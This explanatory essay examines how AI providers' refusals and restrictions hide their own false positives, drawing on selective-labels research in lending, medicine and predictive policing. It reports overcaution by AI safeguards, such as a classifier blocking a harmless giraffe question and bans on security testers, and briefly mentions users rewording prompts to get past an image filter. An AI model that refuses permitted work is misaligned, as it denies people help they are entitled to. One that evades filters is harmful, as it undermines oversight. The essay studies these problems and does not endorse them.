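Let *X* be what the decision-maker has on record about a case before deciding, *D* the decision (1 if favourable, 0 if not) and *Y* the outcome (1 if good, 0 if bad). For an AI assistant, *D* = 1 means that the provider answers the user and *Y* = 1 means that the user is harmless. The provider knows *X* and *D* for every user but *Y* only for those it answers, so it can estimate P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1), the share of answered users who are harmless. To count its false positives, the harmless users it refuses, it needs P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 0), the share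 of refused users who are harmless. It can't calculate that share from the first without further assumptions.

The invented provider restricted 5,250 of its 100,000 users after one suspicious exchange. Suppose it now refuses all their requests. Even if it eventually learns whether each user it answers is malicious, and finds 700 malicious people among the other 94,750, it can conclude only that between 700 and 5,950 of its users, or 0.7 to 5.95 percent, are malicious, unless it already knows how common misuse is. The true figure is 1 percent, but the provider would have exactly the same data if every restricted person were harmless or if every one were an attacker.

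A hundred times as many users wouldn't help. With ten million users and the same rates, the provider would find 70,000 malicious people among those it answered and wouldn't know how many of the 525,000 it refused were malicious. The possible share of malicious users would still range from 0.7 to 5.95 percent.

The missing data also favour stricter rules, because a company can test those on its old data but can't test more lenient ones. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that wanted to automate small loans. If the AI system would have turned down a borrower whom a loan officer had accepted, the company could look up whether that borrower had repaid. It had no repayment records for people whom the officer had turned down and the system would have accepted. D'Amour shows that, in a simple case, the uncertainty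 about a new rule is proportional to the share of people whom the old rule refused and the new one would accept.

If our provider considers raising its threshold from 5 to 6 percent, the change would lift the restriction on all 5,250 restricted people, because their score is 5.7 percent. Its data contain 700 cases of misplaced trust, each of which an analyst can show to the management, but none of the 4,950 cases of misplaced suspicion.

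### When answered users can stand in for refused ones

Statisticians can sometimes fill this gap by using answered people as stand-ins for similar refused people. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact estimates under two assumptions. One is that labels are *missing at random*, meaning that people with the same recorded features had the same chance of a favourable decision whatever their true outcome:

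P(*D* = 1 | *X*, *Y*) = P(*D* = 1 | *X*).

The other is *overlap*, which requires that every kind of person had some chance of a favourable decision, so that P(*D* = 1 | *X* = *x*) > 0 for every *x* that occurs. (The paper uses a stricter version, which keeps this chance from getting arbitrarily close to zero.)

Human decision-makers often violate the missing-at-random assumption because they notice things that nobody records. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) give a medical example in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*. They trained three AI models on the electrocardiograms of emergency patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test of the heart's arteries. Among such patients, the models predicted fairly well who would need a procedure to restore blood flow, with AUCs between 0.740 and 0.770. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random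 patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Among patients whom doctors hadn't tested, the same models did worse than guessing at predicting serious heart trouble in the next 30 days, with AUCs between 0.381 and 0.478.

Schubert and colleagues' explanation is that doctors send a patient with a normal-looking electrocardiogram for an invasive test only when something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Many of the tested patients with normal-looking recordings are therefore ill, and a model that has only the recordings learns to associate normal ones with illness. The comparison is imperfect because untested patients have no test result, so the researchers had to use a different outcome for them. But in a simulation they ran with the same outcome in both groups, the AUC among untested patients fell as low as 0.38.

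Something similar could happen to a provider whose human reviewers clear flagged users after checking their contracts. Nearly everyone who gets help with an exploit will be a genuine tester. A new classifier trained on the conversations without the contracts could learn that requests for exploits are harmless and so underestimate the risk from attackers.

An automated score that depends only on recorded data can satisfy the missing-at-random assumption. But refusing everyone above a fixed threshold violates overlap, the assumption that every user has some chance of an answer. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that overlap is rarely a reasonable assumption even with human decision-makers, because they all reject the cases that look obvious, so those cases never get a label.

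Giving more weight to under-represented cases, the usual remedy for an unrepresentative sample, fails here because some kinds of people are missing altogether. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about credit scoring, where a reweighted sample of past borrowers still includes nobody from any group that the bank rejected entirely. The paper also warns that testing a scoring model on accepted borrowers overestimates its performance. The researchers could check such claims against loans that a lender had approved at random, which are rarely available in this field. Methods that guess whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and then train on those guesses, brought only modest improvements. Correcting the evaluation helped more, and the results suggest that a lender who used the corrected evaluation to decide how many applicants to accept could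 raise profits by about 8 percent.

### A threshold that starts too strict

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) shows that a provider with a bad first rule may never improve it, even by retraining on new data every month.

Their lender gains 1 − *c* from a repaid loan, loses *c* on a default and gets nothing from a refusal. It should therefore lend whenever the chance of repayment, P(*Y* = 1 | *x*), is at least *c*. A provider that restricts users whose risk of misuse is above 5 percent uses the same rule with *c* = 0.95. Neither knows the true probability, so each relies on an estimate learned from past cases.

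Two rules can agree about everyone the lender has accepted so far and disagree about the people it has refused. On the lender's data they earn the same profit, because refused applicants contribute nothing to that profit. One rule may be far better than the other, but the lender has no evidence for preferring it. The paper's first result is based on this. If the starting rule refuses a group whose members would repay often enough, then at least one of the rules that perform best on the collected data is worse than the best possible rule, though a lender might pick a good one by luck.

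Kilbertus and colleagues illustrated the problem with American credit scores, on which a high number means low risk. A new bank expects to make a profit if at least 70 percent of its loans are repaid, but it doesn't know which scores correspond to that rate. It starts with a cautious minimum score and collects repayment data from the people above it. It then fits a logistic regression (an S-shaped curve that turns a score into a probability) to those data, and from then on lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repayment is above 70 percent. The researchers tried starting minimums between 500 and 800. For each, they drew 10,000 credit scores and tested the resulting rule on a million simulated applicants.

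When the bank's starting minimum score was 650 or higher, the resulting rules were essentially useless. Lower starting minimums could lead to nearly optimal rules. The researchers used a sample as large as 10,000 to show that too little data wasn't the cause. The high minimums probably failed because most people with high scores repay, so the repayment curve is almost flat where the bank has data and gives little indication of where repayment drops below 70 percent.

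This simulation has only one round of learning and doesn't show that a strict start always leads to a strict rule. A curve extended beyond its data can be wrong in either direction. The useless rules accepted black and white applicants at about the same rate, as a rule would if it accepted nearly everyone or rejected nearly everyone.

For strictness that persists through many rounds, the paper has a separate result. Let *W*₀(*π*) be the set of cases that a rule *π* refuses, and let *π*′ be the rule after retraining. The update is *non-exploring* if nobody whom the old rule refused is accepted by the new one:

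*W*₀(*π*) ⊆ *W*₀(*π*′).

(The paper prints the two sides in reverse, but its written explanation and its result both require this direction.) Suppose the first rule refuses everyone the best rule would refuse, plus some others. If every update is non-exploring, those others stay refused however often the lender retrains, so it can never reach the best rule.

The formal result also allows for occasional luck. Suppose the update in round *t* has at most a probability *δ*ₜ of accepting someone whom the previous rule refused. Then the probability that the lender still doesn't have the best rule after round *T* satisfies

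Pr[*π*_T ≠ *π*\*] > 1 − (*δ*₀ + *δ*₁ + … + *δ*_T),

where *π*\* is the best rule. With ten terms of 1 percent each, the lender still has the wrong rule with a probability above 90 percent. With a hundred such terms the formula guarantees nothing. "Wrong" is also a demanding standard here, since it includes rules that are only slightly worse than the best one.

Kilbertus and colleagues point out that some common learning methods, such as gradient-boosted trees, update without exploring, because they change a rule only in response to errors on the training data. A lender so cautious that every borrower repays has no errors to learn from. Likewise, a provider that answers only obviously harmless people will have a perfect record and no reason to doubt its threshold. Any errors it does find will be cases where it answered an attacker, so correcting them will make the rule stricter.

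Lowering the initial threshold doesn't remove the problem in principle, because any fixed threshold leaves some people out. The researchers propose giving every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance, which they prove is enough to learn the best rule.

### A fairness gap that always measures zero

A provider may also want to know whether its restrictions fall more heavily on some groups than on others. A common test is *equality of opportunity*, which requires that people who deserve a favourable decision get one equally often in each group. With *Z* standing for the group, the gap is

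P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *Z* = 1) − P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *Z* = 0).

Suppose an assistant answers 600 of 1,000 harmless security testers and 9,900 of 10,000 harmless people in other jobs. The answer rates are 60 and 99 percent, a gap of 39 percentage points. An auditor who has labels only for answered users will find just the 600 harmless testers and 9,900 harmless others who were answered. Both groups will therefore appear to have an answer rate of 100 percent, and the measured gap will be zero.

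The gap among accepted people would be zero for any other numbers as well. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this and shows that two other fairness measures can also be zero on accepted people when the true gap is large. A fairness algorithm that needs labels, and has them only for accepted people, ends up calculating what share of accepted people were accepted, which nobody would deliberately measure.

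The researchers tested the consequences in a simulated lending market, where applicants' credit scores range from 1 to 10, rising after a repayment and falling after a default. One algorithm designed for long-term fairness left an average gap of 0.37 when it could use only the labels of accepted applicants, but 0.05 when it had everyone's true labels. Three other methods without the missing labels, one of which sought only profit, left gaps between 0.30 and 0.41.

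Valdrighi and colleagues proposed a method that predicts the missing labels and accepts some uncertain applicants to improve its predictions. It reduced the gap to 0.03, but the lender made considerably less money. Each simulated lender started with resources of 1,000. Over the simulation, the lender that sought only profit averaged about 1,625 and the fair lender about 1,246.

Missing labels did less harm in another of their simulations, about bail. The fairness algorithm left a gap of 0.06 when no labels were missing and 0.08 when some were. That simulation used a different fairness measure, for which the gap among accepted people isn't automatically zero.

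### When people respond to the model

The lending example so far has applicants who stay the same while the lender learns. Real people adapt, like the artists who reworded their prompts to get past DALL-E 3's filter. Once enough users do this, the filter receives requests that differ from those it was trained on, partly because of the filter itself. Researchers call this *performative prediction*, after the framework that Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in a 2020 paper of the same name.

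In this framework, each model *θ* produces its own population, P_θ, once it is in use. The developer retrains on that population, deploys the new model, and repeats. The process can settle on a *stable* model, meaning the best model for the population it produces. The 2020 paper proves that this happens if the loss function (the measure of a model's errors) meets certain mathematical conditions and people don't react too strongly to small changes in the model. A stable model is not necessarily good, because a different model might have produced a population that is easier to predict. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to a large class of learning algorithms, regardless of how people react.

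Work of this kind usually assumes that the developer learns everybody's outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026), a later paper by the same team, instead assumes that the developer learns only the outcomes of people the model accepts. It proves that a single round of retraining can then produce a model as far from the right one as the set of available models allows.

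Their proof is a small example in which nobody reacts to the model. Ten percent of applicants have *x* = 1, the other 90 percent have *x* = −1, and all of them would repay. The model has one adjustable number, *θ*, which must lie between 0 and some maximum *B*. It gives each applicant a score, *θx*, predicts a chance of repayment of 1/(1 + e^(−*θx*)), and accepts everyone whose score is at least 0.

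If every applicant had a label, the best choice would be *θ* = 0. The model would then predict a 50 percent chance of repayment for each applicant, which is too low, but it would accept them all. Any higher *θ* would improve the predictions for the 10 percent and worsen them for the 90 percent.

Suppose the lender starts with a *θ* slightly above 0. Applicants with *x* = −1 have a negative score, so the lender refuses them and never learns that they would repay. All its data come from applicants with *x* = 1, who always repay. The higher *θ* is, the better it fits these applicants, so retraining raises it to *B*. The table shows the result for *B* = 3, using the same loss function as the paper (lower is better).

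| | Trained on everyone (*θ* = 0) | Trained on accepted people (*θ* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted repayment at *x* = 1 | 50% | 95% |
| Predicted repayment at *x* = −1 | 50% | 5% |
| Share of applicants accepted | 100% | 10% |
| Average loss at *x* = 1 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Average loss over all applicants | 0.69 | 2.75 |

To the lender, retraining appears to have worked. The loss it can measure has fallen from 0.69 to 0.05, and everyone it lends to repays. But it wrongly refuses 90 percent of applicants, predicting with great confidence that they would default.

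### Planning for the worst case

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a remedy for lenders that keep a fixed threshold. The lender uses the real outcomes of the people it accepted and assumes only that each refused person's chance of repayment lies between a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*. It then picks the model with the best worst-case performance within those limits.

In detail, let *ℓ*₁ be the model's loss on a refused person if that person would repay, *ℓ*₀ the loss if not, and Δ = *ℓ*₁ − *ℓ*₀. If the true chance of repayment is *α*, the expected loss is *ℓ*₀ + *α*Δ. The method replaces this unknown quantity with

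*ℓ*₀ + log(e^(*l*Δ) + e^(*u*Δ)).

The logarithm is larger than both *l*Δ and *u*Δ, so the formula never understates the expected loss as long as *α* lies between the limits. It is also smooth, which makes it easier to optimise than a plain maximum.

The limits *l* = 0 and *u* = 1 are always correct but rule out no probability, and with them a refused person contributes the least loss when the model predicts a 50 percent chance of harmlessness. That would have prevented the overconfidence in the two-point example. But a provider that requires a 95 percent chance of harmlessness before it answers would keep refusing a harmless user, even though it would be less certain that she is dangerous.

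To get narrower limits, the provider has to assume that similar people have similar chances of being harmless. Let *L* be the most that this chance can change per unit of distance between two people's recorded features. Suppose that 96 percent of a certain kind of answered user are harmless and that *L* = 0.15. A refused user at distance 1 from them must then have a chance of being harmless between 81 and 100 percent. At distance 4 the range is 36 to 100 percent, so the method gives little information about people who are very different from anyone the provider has answered.

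In a simulated lending market with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, this method came closer than any rival to the model a lender would have reached with labels for every applicant. One rival also used data from earlier rounds but performed almost the same as simple retraining on the latest accepted applicants, so here too, more data of the same kind made almost no difference.

The weak point is *L*. The researchers supplied the correct value in the main experiments, and they acknowledge that a lender with a fixed threshold can't work it out from accepted applicants alone. The lender would need to know how quickly risk changes among people it has never accepted, which is very close to what it was trying to find out. In a further test, they estimated *L* from a small group of randomly accepted applicants, but a lender that accepts applicants at random no longer has a strict threshold.

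A wrong value of *L* did limited damage in their simulation. Setting it 50 percent too high increased the distance from the ideal model from 0.212 to 0.282. Setting it 50 percent too low reduced the distance to 0.159, although the method's guarantee no longer held. This was a fairly easy test, because repayment changes gradually with credit scores. Misuse may not change so gradually with a user's record. Two users can have nearly identical records until one of them names a target, and a provider that assumed a small *L* would then be wrong about the people it worries about most.

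### What the results depend on

These proofs concern rules that give refused people no chance. AI assistants are often less rigid, because their refusals are partly random and many restrictions expire or let some answers through. The results apply most directly to bans and blocked safety identifiers.

A provider that used to be more lenient may also have old data on people it would refuse now. These data become less useful as its users change, and they could mislead the provider if users have learned to word their requests differently because of the filter.

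Unlike a bank, a provider could still find out whether it was wrong to refuse someone, because a refused user either meant harm or didn't. When a bank refuses a loan, there is no repayment or default for anyone to discover. Valdrighi and colleagues treat the two cases as versions of the selective labels problem, and their method covers both. If investigators looked into 100 randomly chosen people from the 5,250 restricted ones, they would find about 94 of them harmless. The impossibility results assume that nobody carries out such an investigation.

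Much also depends on how a model extrapolates from people it has data on to people it doesn't. Kozodoi and colleagues note that a model such as logistic regression can legitimately be extended to rejected applicants when labels are missing at random. But the model must also have the right shape, which a bank can't check where it has no data.

A small change to the two-point example shows that the outcome can depend on something as arbitrary as the model's starting values. Suppose the model has a second adjustable number, *a*, so that the score is *a* + *θx*, and starts with *a* = 0 and *θ* = 1. The lender again accepts only applicants with *x* = 1. If it continues training this model step by step on their repayments, *a* and *θ* rise by equal amounts, because they have the same effect on the score when *x* = 1. The score at *x* = −1 is *a* − *θ*, so it stays at −1, and the lender keeps refusing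 90 percent of applicants. If the lender instead trains a new model on the same data, starting with both numbers at 0, they remain equal. The score at *x* = −1 is then 0, and the lender accepts everyone.

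## What do studies of predictive policing show about such loops?

Researchers have spent a decade studying a similar loop in policing. Predictive policing software uses records of past crimes to forecast where the next ones will happen, and the police send patrols there. The officers record the crimes they find, and those records can go into the next forecast. A heavily patrolled district may then seem to have more crime than a district with the same crime rate but fewer patrols. Because many police departments have used such software, the research includes field studies as well as theory and simulations.

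### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with an estimate of drug use that didn't rely on police data. They made the estimate by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population, an artificial set of residents that resembles the real one. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere.

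They then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a large American vendor of predictive policing software, on the police records for each day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about equal in the two groups. It only repeated a pattern already in the records, so this result involves no loop.

Lum and Isaac ran a second simulation to study the loop. They added 20 percent to recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent patrols, and included the extra crimes in later forecasts. The forecasts for targeted places rose further and further above those for other places.

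This study used real police records but simulated the patrols and the extra 20 percent. The Markup (2021), a news organisation, noted that the study didn't use any predictions PredPol had made for a police force. PredPol also doesn't forecast drug crime. Lum replied to such objections in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, arguing that even representative records would become unrepresentative if the police found extra crime wherever the algorithm sent them. That is right, but the amount of extra crime they find has to be measured, and the simulation assumed it.

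### Drawing balls from an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained the loop with a simple mathematical model. One officer patrols two districts, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for every crime on record in A and a black ball for every crime on record in B. Each day has three steps:

1. Draw a ball at random and put it back.
2. Send the officer to the district of that colour.
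3. If the officer finds a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

The officer finds crime at the district's true rate, so the model contains no prejudice. Any error comes from the way the records accumulate.

Suppose first that the two districts have equal crime rates. The officer should spend half the time in each, but the share of red balls settles at a random value. This value follows a Beta(*n*_A, *n*_B) distribution if the urn starts with *n*_A red and *n*_B black balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely. With large starting numbers, the urn stays close to its original split, so the patrols never correct the historical imbalance. If it starts with 609 red balls and 379 black ones, A's long-run share of patrols has a 95 percent chance of being within about three percentage points of 62 percent.

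Now suppose that a patrol finds crime 10 percent of the time in A and 11 percent in B. Ensign and colleagues proved that B's share of patrols then tends to 100 percent, whatever the urn contained at the start. The numbers of balls of the two colours grow like savings accounts that pay 10 and 11 percent interest, where both balances keep growing but the second account eventually holds nearly all the money.

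"Eventually" can mean a very long time. The number of red balls grows roughly as the number of black balls to the power 10/11. If the urn starts with many balls, half of them red and half black, the number of black balls must grow by a factor of 9¹¹, or about 31 billion, before B gets 90 percent of the patrols. No police force will record that many crimes. When crime rates are this close and old records never expire, the realistic danger is that the original split persists.

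The drift is faster when crime rates differ more or when old records expire. Ensign and colleagues ran simulations with Lum and Isaac's Oakland data, removing each ball with a probability of 1 percent a day. They used the district with the most recorded drug incidents, the district with the second most, and one chosen at random. These districts started with counts of 609, 379 and 7, and their estimated true numbers of incidents per day were 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36. The first district therefore had 87 times as many records as the random one, but only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug crime.

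If patrols matched the estimated crime, the busiest district would get 56.7 percent of them when paired with the second-busiest district and 61.0 percent when paired with a randomly chosen one. When only crimes that officers found were added to the urn, the busiest district ended up with 100 percent of patrols in both pairings.

### Adding residents' reports

Police also learn about crimes from residents, who can call from either district wherever the officer happens to be. Let *w* be the weight of officers' discoveries and 1 − *w* the weight of residents' reports. Let *λ*_A and *λ*_B be the true crime rates, and assume that residents report crime in proportion to them. In the long run, A's share of the balls, *x*, must equal its share of the new balls:

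*x* = *λ*_A(*wx* + 1 − *w*) / [*λ*_A(*wx* + 1 − *w*) + *λ*_B(*w*(1 − *x*) + 1 − *w*)].

With residents' reports alone (*w* = 0), the formula gives the correct share, *λ*_A/(*λ*_A + *λ*_B). With officers' discoveries alone (*w* = 1) and unequal rates, the only solutions are 0 and 1, which means one district gets all the patrols. When the two sources have equal weight, districts with rates of 10 and 11 percent get 46.4 and 53.6 percent of the patrols, only 1.2 percentage points away from the correct shares of 47.6 and 52.4 percent.

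Reports weaken the loop because they add balls for a district even on days when nobody patrols it. They don't remove it, because officers still make more discoveries in the district they patrol more. The table gives the busiest Oakland district's share of patrols. The equal-weight figures come from putting the Oakland rates into the formula.

| Paired with | Correct share | Officers' discoveries only | Discoveries and reports, equal weights |
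|---|---|---|---|
| Second-busiest district | 56.7% | 100% | 59.9% |
| Random district | 61.0% | 100% | 65.9% |

### Throwing records away

Ensign and colleagues also found a way to repair the loop. If the officer spends 90 percent of days in A, the police should discard the records of 90 percent of the crimes the officer finds there and 10 percent of those the officer finds in B. Suppose both districts have a crime rate of 10 percent. In 1,000 days, the officer finds 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. After discarding, nine records remain from each district, which correctly reflects their equal crime rates.

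In the urn, this means drawing a second ball after each discovery and adding the new ball only if the two draws differ in colour. A then gains balls at a rate of *xλ*_A(1 − *x*) and B at a rate of (1 − *x*)*λ*_B*x*. Both rates contain the factor *x*(1 − *x*), so new balls arrive in the ratio of the true crime rates. The method is related to inverse propensity weighting, which gives less weight to records that were more likely to be collected, but residents' reports don't need this discount.

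The repair also worked when Ensign and colleagues applied it to the data going into PredPol's algorithm, without changing the algorithm. They ran each simulation 300 times, with each run covering a simulated year. Without the repair, the forecasts varied widely between runs and didn't settle at the correct shares. The repaired forecasts were still noisy but fluctuated around those shares.

The repair requires police to patrol every district at least some of the time. If they always go to the top-ranked places, they have no discoveries from the others to keep or discard. A lender with a fixed minimum score has the same overlap problem. The repair also assumes that officers and residents record crime at its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledged that it might fail if they don't.

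### What happened on real streets

The Los Angeles police tested predictive policing in a randomised trial in three divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. An algorithm chose the boxes on randomly selected days and a police analyst chose them on the others, and the officers didn't know which. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found no significant difference in the racial make-up of the people arrested. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts', but more crime happened there too. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the algorithm's boxes in the third.

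This is good evidence that the algorithm didn't make arrests more racially skewed than the analysts' choices did, but weak evidence about loops. The algorithm used burglaries and car thefts, which victims mostly report themselves, so the arrests didn't feed its forecasts. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* that the trial also didn't examine where patrols concentrate after the algorithm has been used for a long time. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison couldn't reveal bias in arrests if it was equal on both kinds of day.

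Patrols can also prevent crime, which the urn model leaves out. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) studied an American city of more than a million people that used PredPol. In November 2019, the police added two types of burglary to the crimes that determined the boxes. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes but no longer sent them to officers, so Jabri could compare similar places with and without instructions to patrol. She had no data on where officers went.

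Telling officers to patrol certain boxes reduced serious property and violent crime in them by about 2.9 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, or nearly 30 percent. But calls about gunshots, which PredPol also used in its forecasts, rose by about 0.6. The extra gunshot calls could draw patrols back to the same boxes, while the fall in other crimes could send them elsewhere. Since the fall was about five times as large as the rise, the patrols may have corrected the forecasts' focus on those boxes more than they reinforced it. Traffic incidents seemed to rise too, though the evidence was weaker. PredPol didn't use them, but if it had, they could have strengthened the loop, since the police rarely hear of a traffic offence unless an officer sees it.

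Semsar and colleagues' simulation of Baltimore also suggests that the loop can shift patrols towards either black or white neighbourhoods. The simulation used real crime records but simulated 300 days of patrols, and it ignored any effect of patrols on crime. PredPol's algorithm was fairer and more accurate on average than hot spots policing, an older method that sends officers to places where recorded crimes cluster. Both methods produced loops, but PredPol's bias grew faster on most measures. Patrols under PredPol drifted towards black neighbourhoods when the algorithm used only aggravated assaults, but mostly towards white ones when it used all crimes.

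One way to weaken the loop is to leave out crimes that are mainly discovered when an officer is present. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* describes a 2020 field experiment in Pittsburgh that used forecasts of serious crimes whose reporting is less likely to depend on police presence. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) reports that officers made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols, too few to distort the forecasts much.

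But residents' reports are biased too. Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá, Colombia, using a survey of about 10,000 people. Between 13 and 33 percent of victims had gone to the police, depending on the district. Usaquén had the highest share of crime victims and the lowest reporting rate. An algorithm trained only on reported crimes gave it about a fifth of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where 28 percent of victims reported the crime, got 26 percent too many.

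This simulation had no feedback loop, and the error came entirely from unequal reporting. Dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate brought the number of predicted hot spots closer to the true number, but often put them in the wrong parts of the district. The police may also decline to record what residents tell them. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) gives the example of Kensington, where police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from the white working class.

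### Points for being stopped

Some police forces have scored people as well as places, and scoring people is closer to what an AI provider does. In the Los Angeles police's Operation LASER, a person got five points for a known gang affiliation, five for an earlier arrest with a handgun, and one for every recorded police stop. *How Bias Sneaks into Big-Data Policing*, a 2020 article in the University of Texas magazine Life & Letters that draws on a book by Sarah Brayne, reports that police databases listed the 12 "worst" offenders in each division every day and that officers were more likely to approach these people. Each recorded stop then added another point.

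Ten stops added as much to a person's risk score as a gang affiliation and a handgun arrest together, even if the officers found nothing. Microsoft's list of potentially abusive users has a similar weakness, because a wrongly blocked request can count against the user who sent it.

A score can also distort the data that people use to check it. In 2013, Chicago's police drew up a list of about 400 people they considered likely to be involved in gun violence. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the programme in *Predictions put into practice*. According to Fortune (2016), they found that people on the list were no more likely than others to become victims of violence, but more likely to be arrested for it. The police had apparently used the list to look for suspects after shootings. If so, some of the arrests happened because of the list and are not evidence that it was accurate.

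### Watching too much and seeing too little

Suspicion usually leads to more observation in policing, but in an AI assistant it can lead to either more or less. Extra checks on a flagged account are like extra patrols. A refusal is more like withdrawing patrols from a district while keeping its old crime figures on file. The hospital's tester could experience both if a provider checked everything she sent and refused to answer much of it.

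An invented example shows how extra checks can prolong themselves. The tester sends 200 harmless requests a week. The ordinary scan wrongly flags 1 percent of them, and the extra check wrongly flags another 2 percent. The extra checks last a week, and the provider extends them for another week if the account collects at least five flags. If the flags are independent, the account would reach five in about 5 percent of weeks with the ordinary scan alone, and in about 72 percent with the extra check. The extra checks therefore last three and a half weeks on average, compared with just over one week if the provider ignored the flags that only the extra check raised.

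No provider has published figures like these, and OpenAI didn't say whether flags from its extra checks could themselves extend the checks.

Ensign and colleagues' repair would work here. The provider could count only the flags that the ordinary scan would have raised anyway, or give every flag from a checked account a third of its usual weight. The urn also goes wrong partly because it doesn't record patrols that find nothing. If the police divided the crimes they found by the number of patrols, they would get 90/900 in one district and 10/100 in the other, and would see that the rates were equal. If the provider likewise counted the requests that pass, it could use closer watching to clear people.

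The loop is harder to correct when an assistant refuses requests. In policing, discarding most of the records from a heavily patrolled district works because the other district still gets some patrols, but a user who gets no answers produces no follow-ups to reweight. Refusals alone freeze the user's score, whereas the urn model moves towards certainty. If the provider also counts blocked or reworded requests, the score can keep changing.

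### Who reports on an AI account?

Residents' reports weaken the feedback loop in predictive policing because they arrive whether or not a patrol is nearby. The nearest equivalent for an AI account is the user's requests. A refused user can keep sending them, and the ordinary scan treats them the same way whatever her score is. But she sends fewer if she gives up, and the requests show only how suspicious they look, whereas a resident who reports a burglary has usually seen the damage.

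Victims of misuse could provide better evidence. A hospital can report a cyberattack, for example, and investigators may trace it to an account. But victims will rarely know whether the attacker used an AI assistant, or which one. And because victims report harm, their reports can expose an attacker the provider trusted but can rarely show that a user it refused was harmless.

Evidence that clears a user, such as the tester's contract, mostly has to come from the user or someone who knows her, and it is likely to be as uneven as crime reporting in Bogotá. A security company can produce contracts for all its staff, but someone like log4j, who was working on Samsung televisions when OpenAI imposed the ban, may have no client to vouch for the work.

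## How often are harmless users flagged, and how would anyone know?

The comparison between AI assistants and banks is weak in one respect, because a bank eventually finds out whether a borrower repays a loan, but a provider usually doesn't find out what happens after it answers a request. If Codex explains the weakness in the login server, the hospital's tester will repair it, but a thief might use the same explanation to break into another company months later. OpenAI is unlikely to hear about either outcome.

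*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic could not tell from answering the 133 million exchanges whether any were dangerous, whereas a bank that made that many loans without credit checks would soon know how many borrowers had defaulted. To find out, someone has to go back and examine the text of the exchanges.

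Examining a flagged user's case may not settle whether the user is harmless. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists had turned to Claude for work that could have helped somebody develop biological weapons. The fact that work could have helped is much weaker evidence about a user than a missed payment is about a borrower.

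A refusal, however, leaves more evidence than a denied loan does, because reviewers can still read the refused request, and that is often enough to tell whether it was harmless. In June 2026, an unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put exam questions to Anthropic's newly released Claude Fable 5. One of the questions that the safety classifier blocked was about natural selection in a population of giraffes. A reviewer can see that this block was a mistake without tracking what the user did later.

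So the results about lenders don't carry over in their strict form. Users come without a label whether they were answered or refused, and a provider can investigate both groups. But the choice to answer or refuse still affects how good the evidence is. Reading the request is enough to judge the giraffe case but not the login server case, where the follow-up would help most and a refusal prevents it. Reports of actual harm can come only from requests that the provider answered. Unlike a bank, which learns most about the applicants it approves, a provider whose reviewers look mainly at people it has already flagged will know a lot about suspicious users and very little about everyone else.

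Undiscovered harm also weakens the argument for leniency. A lender's records identify nearly everyone it wrongly trusted, but an AI provider's records may identify hardly any of them. If investigators trace one attacker in 20, five known attackers imply about 100 in total, and a provider that counts everyone else as harmless will overestimate how safe its lenient decisions were.

### Substitutes for the truth

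Providers that want labels have to use substitutes, and each has its own typical error.

| Substitute | What it can show | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review of the conversation | Whether an answer would help an attacker | The same words can come from a tester or a thief |
| Later behaviour | Whether a harmless purpose emerges | Refused users leave less of it, and careful attackers behave well |
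| Verified occupation | Whether the user has a legitimate reason to ask | It leaves out students and hobbyists, and clears dishonest insiders |
| Reports from outside | Whether somebody suffered harm | Victims rarely know which assistant the attacker used, if any |
| Confirmed incidents | That a particular user did harm | They are very few, and their absence clears nobody |

Expert review is probably the most practical method, since the provider needs only the text and someone qualified to read it. Its limits are clearest in medicine. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody could learn whether they would have recovered, because doctors had limited their treatment or another fatal condition had intervened. Three to five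 experts reviewed each of these cases and estimated the patient's chances of recovery.

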